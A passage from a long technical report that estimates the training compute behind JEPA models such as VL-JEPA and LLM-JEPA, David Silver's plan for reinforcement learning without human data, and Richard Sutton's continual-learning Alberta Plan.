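Here ŝ_i is the predicted embedding for video i, s_i is the embedding of its correct answer, and τ is a constant that controls how much weight the loss gives to wrong answers close to the prediction. The loss is low when each prediction is close to its own answer and far from the others. If all answers had the same embedding, the model could not distinguish the correct answer from the others, and the loss would be high.

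After pretraining on 3.3 billion samples, VL-JEPA averaged 52.5% on eight video-classification tests it had not trained for. The best rival, Meta's Perception Encoder, scored 44.7% after 86 billion samples. VL-JEPA was stronger at recognizing actions and weaker on tests that depend mostly on appearance. A version fine-tuned to answer questions scored 61.5% on a visual reasoning test, close to the 62.0% of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters to VL-JEPA's 1.6 billion. But Chen and colleagues chose question tests that emphasize perception over knowledge and reasoning. They do not offer VL-JEPA as a general replacement for token-generating models, which they say excel at reasoning, using tools and acting as agents.

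One result suggests that language helps even with predicting physical events. The kitchen benchmark from the previous section can also test predictions of what the cook will do more than one second ahead. With the same small vision encoder, V-JEPA 2 alone scored 32.7 at one second and 7.1 at ten seconds, while VL-JEPA scored 34.2 and 11.7. VL-JEPA's relative advantage therefore grew from about 5% to 65%. What a cook does ten seconds from now depends on the recipe, and captions describe recipes. However, VL-JEPA had also trained on many more videos, so language may not explain the whole advantage.

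### Predicting embeddings or tokens

Chen and colleagues compared the two training objectives by training one model to predict embeddings and another to predict tokens, on the same data and for the same number of steps. Both used a frozen Perception Encoder for vision instead of V-JEPA 2. The token model contained all of Llama-3.2-1B, while the embedding model used a predictor half that size, made from Llama's upper layers.

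The team scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and short phrases a model's caption shares with captions written by people. Phrases that are rare in the dataset count for more, so matching "whisking eggs" raises the score more than matching "a person". Good captioning systems score above 100 on easier collections of photographs.

After 500,000 samples, the two models performed about equally. After 15 million, the embedding model had a CIDEr score of 14.8, compared with 7.1 for the token model. In classification, the correct label was among the embedding model's top five predictions 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the token model.

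The embedding model clearly learned faster, but 15 million samples is less than half a percent of what VL-JEPA's full pretraining used. The embedding model's captioning score barely rose between 5 million samples (14.7) and 15 million (14.8), so the token model might catch up in a longer run. The classification test also favors the embedding model, because picking the label with the nearest embedding is almost exactly what InfoNCE trains it to do.

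It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from predicting embeddings and how much from contrasting right and wrong answers. In a separate experiment with a frozen text encoder, the team replaced InfoNCE, the contrastive loss, with a plain squared distance like LeWorldModel's prediction loss, and classification accuracy fell from 23.3% to 13.5%. Contrastive training is also used outside JEPAs, as in OpenAI's CLIP, which has used it to match images to captions since 2021.

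Both models in the main comparison started from Llama's weights, so it cannot show whether a JEPA could do without them.

### Removing the borrowed weights

The most useful evidence for that is a set of ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to see how much it matters. Each model was trained on 5 million samples. The table shows the change in percentage points from the standard setting in the same group of runs.

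| Change to VL-JEPA | Classification | Retrieval | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights in the predictor instead of Llama's | +0.8 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| No pretraining on captions | −21.7 | −17.3 | −3.6 |
| Text encoder frozen | −7.3 | −4.3 | −1.1 |
| Text encoder learning at full speed | −3.6 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3 text encoder, 0.6 billion parameters | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 text encoder, 8 billion parameters | +10.1 | +5.4 | −0.6 |
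| Perception Encoder's largest text encoder | +14.4 | +7.9 | −0.7 |

The first row is the most direct evidence on whether a JEPA could start from scratch. Without Llama's weights, the predictor did slightly better at classification and retrieval (finding the video that matches a description), but slightly worse at answering questions, the task that depends most on reading the prompt. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, and a difference of 0.2 or 0.8 points could easily be chance. Llama's weights probably made little difference to classification and retrieval, and may have helped a little with questions.

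The text encoder mattered much more. Replacing EmbeddingGemma with the largest encoder in Alibaba's Qwen3 family raised classification accuracy from 19.5% to 29.6%. About half of that gain came with size, since the smallest Qwen3 encoder reached 24.5%. The Perception Encoder's text encoder did better still, at 33.9%, with about a fifteenth as many parameters as the largest Qwen3 model. It had learned from captions paired with images, which seems to help more here than using a larger language model. None of these changes improved question answering.

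The experiments have a large gap, because the text encoder was pretrained in every variant. Nobody tried one with random weights. The best results came from letting EmbeddingGemma change at a twentieth of the normal speed, and accuracy fell when it learned at full speed, which suggests that its earlier training was worth preserving, at least in a short run. Even the model with a random predictor therefore learned to imitate targets supplied by a descendant of a language model. (The team describes randomizing the predictor's transformer layers and does not mention replacing Llama's token embeddings.)

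Some of VL-JEPA's training data also came from models. *Action100M* (2026), which describes the video data, lists action descriptions and captions written by PerceptionLM-3B, a vision-language model, and image captions from another model. VL-JEPA would therefore still depend on language models even if its training started from random weights.

### Fresh and inherited compute

Pretraining ran for four weeks on 192 Nvidia H200 GPUs, or about 129,000 GPU-hours. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so if the GPUs ran at 40% of peak, the total would be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

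Counting the operations gives a much lower figure. The vision encoder makes 256 tokens from a still image or from each pair of video frames, so the 3.3 billion samples come to about 1.9 × 10^12 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the predictor used about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the two encoders bring the total to roughly 8 × 10^21. The estimates may differ because the chips were idle most of the time while video loaded, or because the count misses some of the work. VL-JEPA's fresh compute was probably between 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

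The Llama model that VL-JEPA borrowed from took more compute to train than VL-JEPA did. According to Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card, training took 370,000 H100-hours, almost three times VL-JEPA's chip time. The model has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or eight times VL-JEPA's total by the same counting method.

That still leaves out the compute used to train the larger models behind the small Llama model. Meta made the small model by pruning a larger network, which means cutting parts out of it, and then trained it partly to match the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. If those two models were trained on as much text as the 405-billion-parameter version, training them took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

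| Part of VL-JEPA | Compute already spent on its source (FLOP) | Further compute behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder (V-JEPA 2) | about 4 × 10^21 | DINOv2, which helped choose the videos |
| Predictor (half the layers of Llama-3.2-1B) | about 7 × 10^22 | about 7 × 10^24 in two larger Llama models |
| Text encoder (EmbeddingGemma) | about 2 × 10^20 | Gemma 3 and other large models |

The figure for EmbeddingGemma is low because only about 100 million of its parameters do the main processing, according to Google's *Introducing EmbeddingGemma*. The rest are a lookup table for tokens. But the research paper *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes the model as based on Gemma 3, a family of language models, with knowledge taken from larger models.

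Training the models that VL-JEPA used directly took about nine times as many operations as training VL-JEPA itself, or nearly a thousand times as many if the larger Llama models are included. These ratios don't show how much compute a JEPA of this kind requires, because almost all of the earlier compute went into the Llama models, and the ablation suggests that VL-JEPA would have scored about two points lower in question answering without Llama's weights.

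### Joining V-JEPA 2 to a language model

Meta's V-JEPA 2 team had earlier combined the two kinds of model in another way, keeping the whole language model. A small connecting network converted V-JEPA 2's embeddings into inputs that the language model processed together with the words of a question to generate an answer. The team trained the connecting network on image captions, then the combined system on questions about images, and finally on video captions and questions.

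Assran and colleagues first paired Qwen2-7B, a language model from Alibaba, with V-JEPA 2 and with each of three image encoders, keeping all the encoders frozen. With V-JEPA 2, the system averaged 52.3% on seven video tests, against 49.1% with the Perception Encoder and 45.7% with DINOv2. The gains were largest on tests where the order of events mattered. The Perception Encoder had learned from captions, but V-JEPA 2 had never trained on text, so an encoder evidently doesn't need training on text to be useful to a language model.

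With more training data and Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose to 59.5%, against 56.7% for the best earlier system of that size. The model scored lower than that system on two of the seven tests.

In this arrangement, language models get a better vision encoder but still produce the answers. If Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as the largest Llama 3.1 model was, its training used about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, at least 25 times as much as V-JEPA 2's. The team also suggests building on this work to give V-JEPA 2's robots goals in words instead of pictures. Such a robot could keep its separately trained world model and still rely on a language model to understand instructions.

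### Adding a joint-embedding loss to a language model

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, kept the language model and changed its training. Their method needs pairs of texts that express the same thing in different forms, such as an English description of a search pattern and the code for it. The model still learns to predict tokens, but it must also predict the embedding of the code from that of the description:

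L = L_token + λ × d(Pred(Enc(Text)), Enc(Code))

L_token is the usual next-token loss, d measures the angle between two embeddings, and the constant λ weights the second term. The language model serves as both Enc and Pred. Its internal state after the last token is the embedding, and extra tokens at the end of the description allow more computation for the prediction. The model processes the two texts separately, so it cannot copy the answer.

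Adding the joint-embedding loss raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B from 57.3% to 71.5% on a dataset of English descriptions and search patterns. Gains elsewhere were often much smaller, such as Qwen3-1.7B's improvement from 44.3% to 45.0% on school mathematics problems. Ordinary training did not reduce the joint-embedding loss by itself, and adding that loss did not make next-token prediction worse.

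Huang and colleagues also trained the Llama architecture from random weights on the search-pattern data, and the extra loss raised accuracy from 54.4% to 60.6%. They had to count any output that began with the right pattern as correct, because the dataset was too small for the model to learn when to stop. This shows that the extra loss can help without pretrained weights, though much of the training signal still came from token prediction.

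The method roughly doubles the compute for each pass through the data. Applying the new loss to only a quarter of the batches cuts the extra compute to about 25%, and at equal compute this version reached 73%, against 64% when the loss applied to every batch. The need for paired texts is a harder limit, and the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) calls it the method's main weakness. Most of the text that language models learn from does not come in pairs.

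Follow-up papers have tried to reduce both requirements. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) was designed to remove the need for pairs, according to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026). *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) adapts the idea to diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, and cuts the extra training compute from 100% to 33%.

In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) found that LLM-JEPA could match the two embeddings almost perfectly and still write the wrong pattern. They had the model revisit earlier training examples, which raised accuracy from 68.8% to 83.7% at equal compute. Most of that gain remained when they applied the extra loss to current examples instead of old ones. Their runs used about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Training the Llama model they started from took nearly 300,000 times as much.

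### Text without token prediction

LLM-JEPA and DLLM-JEPA both keep a loss for predicting words. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained a JEPA without one. They started from random weights and trained it on 100,000 English sentences to predict the embeddings of short hidden stretches of text, using squared error as the loss. For comparison, they trained an image JEPA on 100,000 pictures. The image model remained stable, but the text model's embeddings collapsed, and the same happened with five different samples of sentences.

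Their explanation is the one behind blurred video predictions: under squared error, the best single guess is an average. If z is the embedding of the hidden words, the loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = (prediction − average z)² + variance of z

A better predictor can shrink the first part, but the second remains as long as the embeddings of the possible answers differ. In "She put the cup on the …", the missing word could be "table", "shelf" or "floor", and the average of their embeddings may not represent any of them. The encoder can reduce the variance by giving the three words similar embeddings, but this loses the difference between a shelf and a floor. A hidden patch of a photograph usually varies less, because the surrounding pixels limit what can be there.

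In the light-switch example, "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" describe one event, so a text encoder loses little by merging them. A table and a shelf are different places, so the encoder has to keep them separate. It must learn to distinguish these cases. VL-JEPA relies on EmbeddingGemma's earlier training and on a contrastive loss that pushes different answers apart, and the video rules out many answers in advance. LLM-JEPA relies on token prediction and on pairs that people have already matched.

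Dinh and Vo do not claim that a text JEPA is impossible. Their experiment was small, and its only safeguard against collapse was the older method, a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which failed on text. They argue on theoretical grounds that SIGReg would not guarantee a good result either, because it controls the overall spread of the embeddings but not how well the context determines each one. Meta's data2vec, from 2022, is a counterexample to any general claim of failure, though it does not generate text. It learns to represent text by predicting embeddings instead of tokens, and the survey of alternatives to token prediction describes its results as competitive in language, vision and speech.

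### Whether the borrowing is necessary

An advocate of JEPAs can reply that borrowing is merely convenient. Llama's weights were free to download, so using them was easier than testing whether VL-JEPA needed them, and the ablation suggests that it mostly didn't. V-JEPA 2 learned visual representations without any text. Even the text encoder could perhaps start from random weights, as CLIP's did, and learn the meaning of words from the images they describe.

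CLIP is also a reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues tested whether text encoders could recognize that two descriptions of a picture agree and that a third, with two objects swapped, does not. CLIP's encoder was right 13.5% of the time and VL-JEPA's 42.0%. We would expect this gap if training on ordinary text teaches an encoder how word order changes meaning. But the team did not report EmbeddingGemma's score before VL-JEPA's training, so some of the advantage may have come from that training.

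A direct test would repeat VL-JEPA's full training three times, starting with random weights in the predictor, in the text encoder, and in both. The token embeddings would also have to start from random values, and people would have to write all the captions. Researchers would then compare the models at several points during training, on perception and on questions that need knowledge and reasoning.

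If the random versions caught up, the extra training they needed would show how much compute the borrowed weights had saved. For example, if VL-JEPA had to train twice as long without those weights, the saving would be at most about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the compute used in the largest language-model run. If the random versions stayed behind on knowledge and reasoning however long they trained, a JEPA that had to talk about the world would need a language model or something trained much like one, and its compute requirement would include the compute used to train that model.

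At $2 per GPU-hour, three more runs would cost about $800,000, less than a thousandth of what AMI Labs has raised.

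## Reinforcement learning without human data

Joint-embedding models still learn from videos and captions that people made. The British computer scientist David Silver proposes an agent that uses no human data, starting from random weights and learning everything by trial and error. At Google DeepMind, Silver led the research behind AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). AMI Labs had raised slightly less a month earlier.

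In a joint announcement published by Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable says its planned system, which it calls a superlearner, will discover all knowledge from its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills, "without relying on human data". The company expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, and such a system would be a reset in the strict sense.

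### The argument from experience

Silver makes the case for the plan in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay he wrote with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people can reproduce human abilities but probably can't surpass them in important fields such as mathematics and science. Developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that text doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found yet. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which improves as the agent does.

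Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. Developers often train language models on people's judgments of an answer before anyone has tried it. A rater who doesn't see the merit of an unfamiliar plan will mark it down, so the model learns not to suggest it. Silver and Sutton prefer rewards that measure consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material. They also imagine an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical event as the work of spirits. People gave up such explanations by testing them against the world, which an agent that only imitates people can't do.

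The essay is less strict about human data than Ineffable. It predicts that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, and suggests that users' feedback could shape the reward, so that a little human data guides a lot of independent learning. It also says that experience and human data overlap, since a dog learns only from experience but much of that experience involves people. By that standard, an agent that taught itself to read in a library would be learning from experience, even though people wrote the books.

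Both versions rest on an older hypothesis from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that maximizing reward is enough to produce knowledge, perception and the other abilities that make up intelligence. A simple goal in a complicated environment can require many skills. For example, a squirrel has to climb, remember and watch for rivals in order to eat. Even if the hypothesis is right, it sets no limit on how much experience an agent would need.

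### AlphaGo Zero

Silver's best precedent is in Go. The original AlphaGo learned to imitate moves from about 160,000 games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 from random weights, with only the rules of the game.

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a board and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move, and the other is v, a prediction of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations. It uses the rules to work out the positions they lead to and the network to judge them, and it spends more of its search on moves that turn out well. The share of the search that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. When the game ends with result z, training reduces

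loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

where the sum runs over all moves a. (A small penalty on large weights is left out.) The first term teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to guess immediately what the search took 1,600 steps to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That earlier version had a rating of about 3,700 on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess and Go players. AlphaGo Master, which DeepMind built with the new network design and training method but still started from human games, reached 4,858. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training with a larger network. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came while the system still used human games, so Huang and Lin overstate the effect of removing those games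 when they credit it with the whole rise to over 5,000.

Learning a single board game without human data took AlphaGo Zero a lot of compute. Its larger network had about 47 million parameters and applied them at all 361 points of the board, so evaluating one position took about 3.4 × 10^10 operations. It played 29 million games in 40 days. If a game lasted 200 moves, with 1,600 positions evaluated per move, the total was 9.3 × 10^12 positions and about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, at least ten times what V-JEPA 2 used.

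Almost all of that compute went into playing. DeepMind trained the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, which took only about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. An agent that learns from its own experience needs compute to produce its data as well as to train on it, and here producing the data took about 500 times as much compute as training.

### AlphaStar and AlphaProof

DeepMind still relied on human data for the video game StarCraft II. Players see only part of the map and must manage an economy and an army through thousands of actions, with about 10^26 options at each step. AlphaStar started by imitating 971,000 human games. It then improved in a league of agents that played each other, and in 2019 ranked above 99.8% of human players. Human games influenced this later training too, because DeepMind penalized agents for straying far from human play and sometimes rewarded them for following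 a human player's opening.

DeepMind's researchers also tried training without any human data. The resulting agent was far weaker than the full system, and weaker even than one trained only to imitate people. An agent that starts with random actions rarely gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army in the right order, so it has little chance to learn that this sequence wins games. Three of the cofounders Kahn names at Silver's new company worked on AlphaStar, so they know this problem well.

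AlphaStar's league had 12 agents, and each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the total was about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. By this estimate, AlphaStar used less compute than AlphaGo Zero, even though its game has far more possible actions. We would expect this if human games save an agent much of the exploration.

AlphaProof, from 2024, relied even more on people's work. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a descendant of AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. AlphaProof treats a proof as a game in which each move is a step written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical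 Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal.

But AlphaProof didn't start from random weights. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning method. Silver and Sutton write that it was first given about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million human-written problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal versions of them. It could also spend several more days training on a hard problem and its variants.

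AlphaProof made a thousand times as many proofs as it was given, which supports the view that experience can become the main source of data. Because it was given proofs to start with, it doesn't show that an agent can find its first proofs without help.

### Why open-ended tasks are harder than Go

An untrained network learns something from every game of Go it plays against itself, because one side wins even when both choose moves at random. Its opponent is also always about as strong as it is. Huang and Lin call Go the ultimate test of machine intelligence because it has about 10^170 legal positions. That number makes Go hard to solve by brute force, but it matters less for learning by trial and error.

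Most attempts at an open-ended task, such as proving a hard theorem or designing a drug, simply fail. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average change to the weights is proportional to

average of [ R × ∇ log π(answer) ]

R is the reward, π(answer) is the probability the network gave to the answer it tried, and ∇ log π(answer) is the change in weights that would make that answer more likely. If every attempt earns zero reward, the weights don't change and the agent learns nothing.

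Suppose that the only correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A network that picks tokens at random has to get all 20 right, so its chance is

(1 / 50,000)^20 ≈ 10^−94

Finding the answer once would take about 10^94 tries. Even if each try took a single operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the largest so far, would have roughly one chance in 10^67 of finding it.

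A pretrained model might produce a correct 20-token answer once in a thousand tries, which only requires it to give each correct token a probability of about 71%. If the model has 100 billion parameters, each try takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP, and a thousand tries take about ten seconds on one H100 chip. Once a try succeeds, reinforcement learning can make that answer more likely.

The example is somewhat unfair to Silver. A question usually has many acceptable answers, though even a trillion of them would only reduce the number of tries to 10^82. More importantly, Ineffable's superlearner is supposed to begin with motor skills and work its way up, rather than start as a random network typing English sentences. The calculation shows why it needs some gradual path like this.

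### Partial rewards, easier tasks and simulators

Rewarding partial progress can provide a path. If the agent in the example got a reward after each correct token, it would need about 50,000 guesses for each of the 20 positions, or a million in all, instead of 10^94 attempts at the whole answer. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, started from random weights and used no human games, but its developers rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as earning gold and killing opponents. Its training took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP over ten months.

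OpenAI's researchers could design those rewards because they knew how people win at Dota, but nobody knows which intermediate steps lead to an undiscovered law of physics. Silver and Sutton answer that the world has many usable signals, such as profit, energy consumption and exam results, and that a network could combine them to suit a user's goal. But a signal helps only if the agent can sometimes improve it. For example, an agent that outputs random noise will never improve a student's Spanish exam result, even though that result is a good measure of teaching.

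Another approach is a curriculum, in which the agent starts with easy tasks and uses each skill it learns to learn the next. Self-play provides a curriculum automatically, because the opponent improves with the agent. For AlphaProof, people and a language model provided the curriculum. EQT Ventures, another investor in Ineffable, points to evolution, which produced minds capable of mathematics with survival as the only feedback and no intelligence to imitate. This shows that intelligence can arise without imitation, but evolution took billions of years.

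An agent that had to practice in the physical world would also learn slowly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug would still need trials, which take time. Simulators avoid this delay, and Ineffable evidently plans to rely on them. Huang and Lin write of "a world built to teach it". Nvidia, which is helping Ineffable design its training system, expects AI to shift toward models that learn through simulation and experience.

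Somebody has to build the simulated world, and if people program it, they choose the physics, objects and tasks, so their knowledge enters through the simulator instead of the training data. An agent in a simulation of moving bodies might learn to walk and throw, and perhaps rediscover the equations its programmers used, but it could not discover how cells work unless they had simulated cells. A learned simulator such as Nvidia's Cosmos could be richer, but Cosmos was trained on millions of hours of video. A superlearner trained inside it would therefore depend indirectly on human data and on the compute used to train Cosmos. If language models wrote the simulators, pretrained models would be doing some of the research.

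Sutton is also skeptical of simulators. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* says the company the two now run is based on the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. In their joint essay, Silver and Sutton say that earlier agents mastered simulators but never moved from them to real-world problems, which are open-ended and have rewards that are hard to define. Neither Nvidia's announcement nor Google Cloud's describes how Ineffable's simulators would close that gap.

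Mathematics is the most promising domain for reinforcement learning without human data. Lean can check a proof of almost any theorem with little compute, and a proof that passes is correct, so there is no gap between simulator and reality. An agent could start by proving trivial statements and build on them. But there are infinitely many trivial statements, so the agent would have to decide which theorems were worth pursuing. AlphaProof didn't have to do this because people had already chosen its problems.

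### The mathematics results of October 2026

Silver told Nvidia that researchers have "largely solved" the problem of building systems that know what people already know, but that systems which discover new knowledge need "a very different approach". The essay says that agents trained by human-centered reinforcement learning cannot go beyond existing human knowledge.

Taken literally, the claim that language models can only copy people is now false, because they have found proofs that nobody had found before. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company gave the model about 4,000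 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been open since 1991 (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). A version of the proof in Lean followed within a day.

Silver could reply that the criticism was of imitation, not language models as such. The essay says that imitation "in isolation" probably can't reach superhuman intelligence, and it describes AlphaProof and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as early signs of the era of experience. Both started from pretrained language models. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and answers in mathematics can be checked. On this reading, October's results are a success for learning from experience.

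This defends the essay well but does little to support Ineffable's plan, because there is less reason to discard a pretrained model if reinforcement learning can make discoveries on top of it.

A better argument for starting from nothing is that OpenAI's models answered questions people had posed, using mostly human concepts. Huang and Lin hope for branches of mathematics that nobody has thought to ask about. A model that starts with human concepts may never look for others, much as the imagined agent of 5,000 years ago would have kept explaining things by spirits. October's results can't rule this out, since OpenAI chose problems mathematicians already cared about. Go offers some evidence on how much a human starting point limits a system. AlphaGo Master, which started from human data, finished 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero but more than 1,100 above the version that beat Lee. Master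 was already far stronger than any human player, and some of the gap between it and Zero may be due to other differences between the two systems.

### What Ineffable has so far

*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, June 2026) described Ineffable as a company with grand ambitions and no product. Ineffable's announcements with Google Cloud and Nvidia cover aims and hardware but report no experiments, so outsiders can't yet judge its method from them. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who will lead the company's reinforcement learning, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and takes this as a sign that Ineffable will automate some of its own research.

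The company has begun its work with Nvidia on Grace Blackwell chips, the generation that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. It will then rent a cluster of A5X, a Google Cloud service built on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Google Cloud calls the cluster one of the largest of its kind but doesn't give its size. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported in October that A5X would be generally available in Europe in November, so any large run on it has probably only just begun.

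Ineffable's budget sets a rough limit on its compute. Google can connect up to 80,000 of these chips at one site, but even at $2 per chip-hour, renting that many for a year would cost $1.4 billion, more than the whole seed round. Spending half the round on H100 chips instead would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly what half of AMI Labs' money would buy. That is less than half the compute used in the largest language-model run, but more than a thousand times what AlphaGo Zero used.

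### Whether it would take more compute or less

There is a reasonable case that a superlearner would need less compute. AlphaGo Zero's network was tiny compared with language models, and a superlearner would not have to use compute to memorize the contents of the internet. Methods also improve quickly once someone has shown that they work. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that cut the compute needed for self-play fiftyfold compared with similar systems, though some of the reduction came from techniques specific to Go.

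But the evidence suggests that learning without human data would take more compute. Exploration takes a lot of compute even when rewards are easy to find, as they are in Go, and a general agent would have to learn thousands of tasks where rewards are much rarer. It would also have to rediscover what people wrote down over thousands of years, which a language model gets from its training text. Silver's partners don't promise to reduce compute either, and the Google Cloud announcement says that learning from experience requires "enormous computational scale".

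It is very hard to estimate how much more compute this approach would need. The high-end estimate is the compute needed to repeat evolution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed the equivalent of about 10^41 FLOP in total. That is 10^14 times the largest training run so far, and reaching it would take 20 years if affordable compute kept growing fivefold a year, or 35 years at 2.5-fold. Engineers should need far less compute than evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence, but nobody knows whether they would save three orders of magnitude or thirteen.

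Anyone who expects Silver's strict version to win should therefore raise their estimate of the compute required and widen its range, mostly upward. Silver could avoid much of that compute by letting the agent start from a pretrained model, as AlphaProof did. Only the reinforcement learning would then need new compute, and the change of approach would no longer be a reset.

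## Continual-learning agents

Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author on the essay about experience, wants to build an agent that has no separate training phase and keeps adjusting its weights for as long as it runs. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, covered a lecture he gave there in May and reports that he considers language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. But his program would reset the compute needed for advanced AI only if the agent could not start from a pretrained model.

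### The Alberta Plan

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski set out a five-to-ten-year plan with twelve steps toward a continual-learning agent. At each moment, the agent receives an observation and a reward (a single number) and responds with an action. It learns and plans at every step, a principle they call temporal uniformity. They give low priority to special training sets and human help because they think such methods don't scale with computing power.

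The agent has four main parts. Take a household robot that earns reward by making tea.

- Perception condenses everything the robot has sensed into a state, such as "in the kitchen, holding an empty kettle".
- The policy picks the next action.
- The value function predicts how well things will go from the current state.
- The transition model predicts where an action will lead.

Rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, so the robot learns from changes in its own predictions. At each step it computes

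δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, r̄ is the average reward per step, and V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the old and new states. When the water starts to heat, tea becomes more likely and V rises. That makes δ positive, which strengthens the habit of switching the kettle on, minutes before anyone drinks the tea. In Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton applied the same idea to a ten-year project such as founding a company, where each sign of progress rewards the steps that led to it.

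### Options and knowledge

A robot that planned every movement of its fingers would never finish planning breakfast. Sutton's answer is OaK, short for options and knowledge, which is step eleven of the plan. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Knowledge consists largely of predictions about where options lead. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that hosted the May lecture, lists five steps by which the agent makes its own abstractions. For the robot they might go like this:

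1. It creates a feature, a signal that is high when water is boiling.
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature high without giving up much reward on the way.
3. By trial and error it learns an option that solves the problem: fill the kettle, switch it on, and stop when the water boils.
4. It learns a model of the option. Starting with an empty kettle, the option ends about three minutes later with boiling water.
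5. It plans with the model, treating "boil water" as one step in making tea.

To compare options, the robot can score each as

score = reward along the way − r̄ × duration + V(predicted end state)

Suppose the robot normally earns one point a minute, and having boiling water is worth 10 points. The kettle takes three minutes, so it scores 7. A saucepan takes eight minutes and scores 2, so the robot uses the kettle. If someone replaces the kettle with a slower one, the robot finds that its prediction of three minutes was wrong and corrects it.

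The agent also keeps checking which of its abstractions are useful. The robot might create a feature for the hum of the refrigerator and learn an option that activates it by opening the door. If the option never helps with planning, OaK deletes it and its model and tries another feature. The agent can combine options to get boiling water and a clean cup at once.

Much of this is still a design. Sutton and colleagues call perception perhaps the least understood part of the agent, and say it is still unclear how to plan effectively in general. After hearing Sutton present OaK in 2025, galtay wrote a blog post describing ideas that Sutton hadn't fully worked out.

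LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC both learn a model and then plan with it, so Sutton overstated the gap when he told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that the field has no instances of an agent doing this. His former student Khurram Javed immediately narrowed the claim to agents that plan with abstractions they discovered themselves. The narrower claim is better supported, because both JEPAs predict over fixed, short intervals and nothing in them corresponds to an abstract action such as "boil water".

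### Catastrophic forgetting

An agent that never stops learning must take in new knowledge without losing what it already knows. Neural networks are bad at this because the same weights store many pieces of knowledge.

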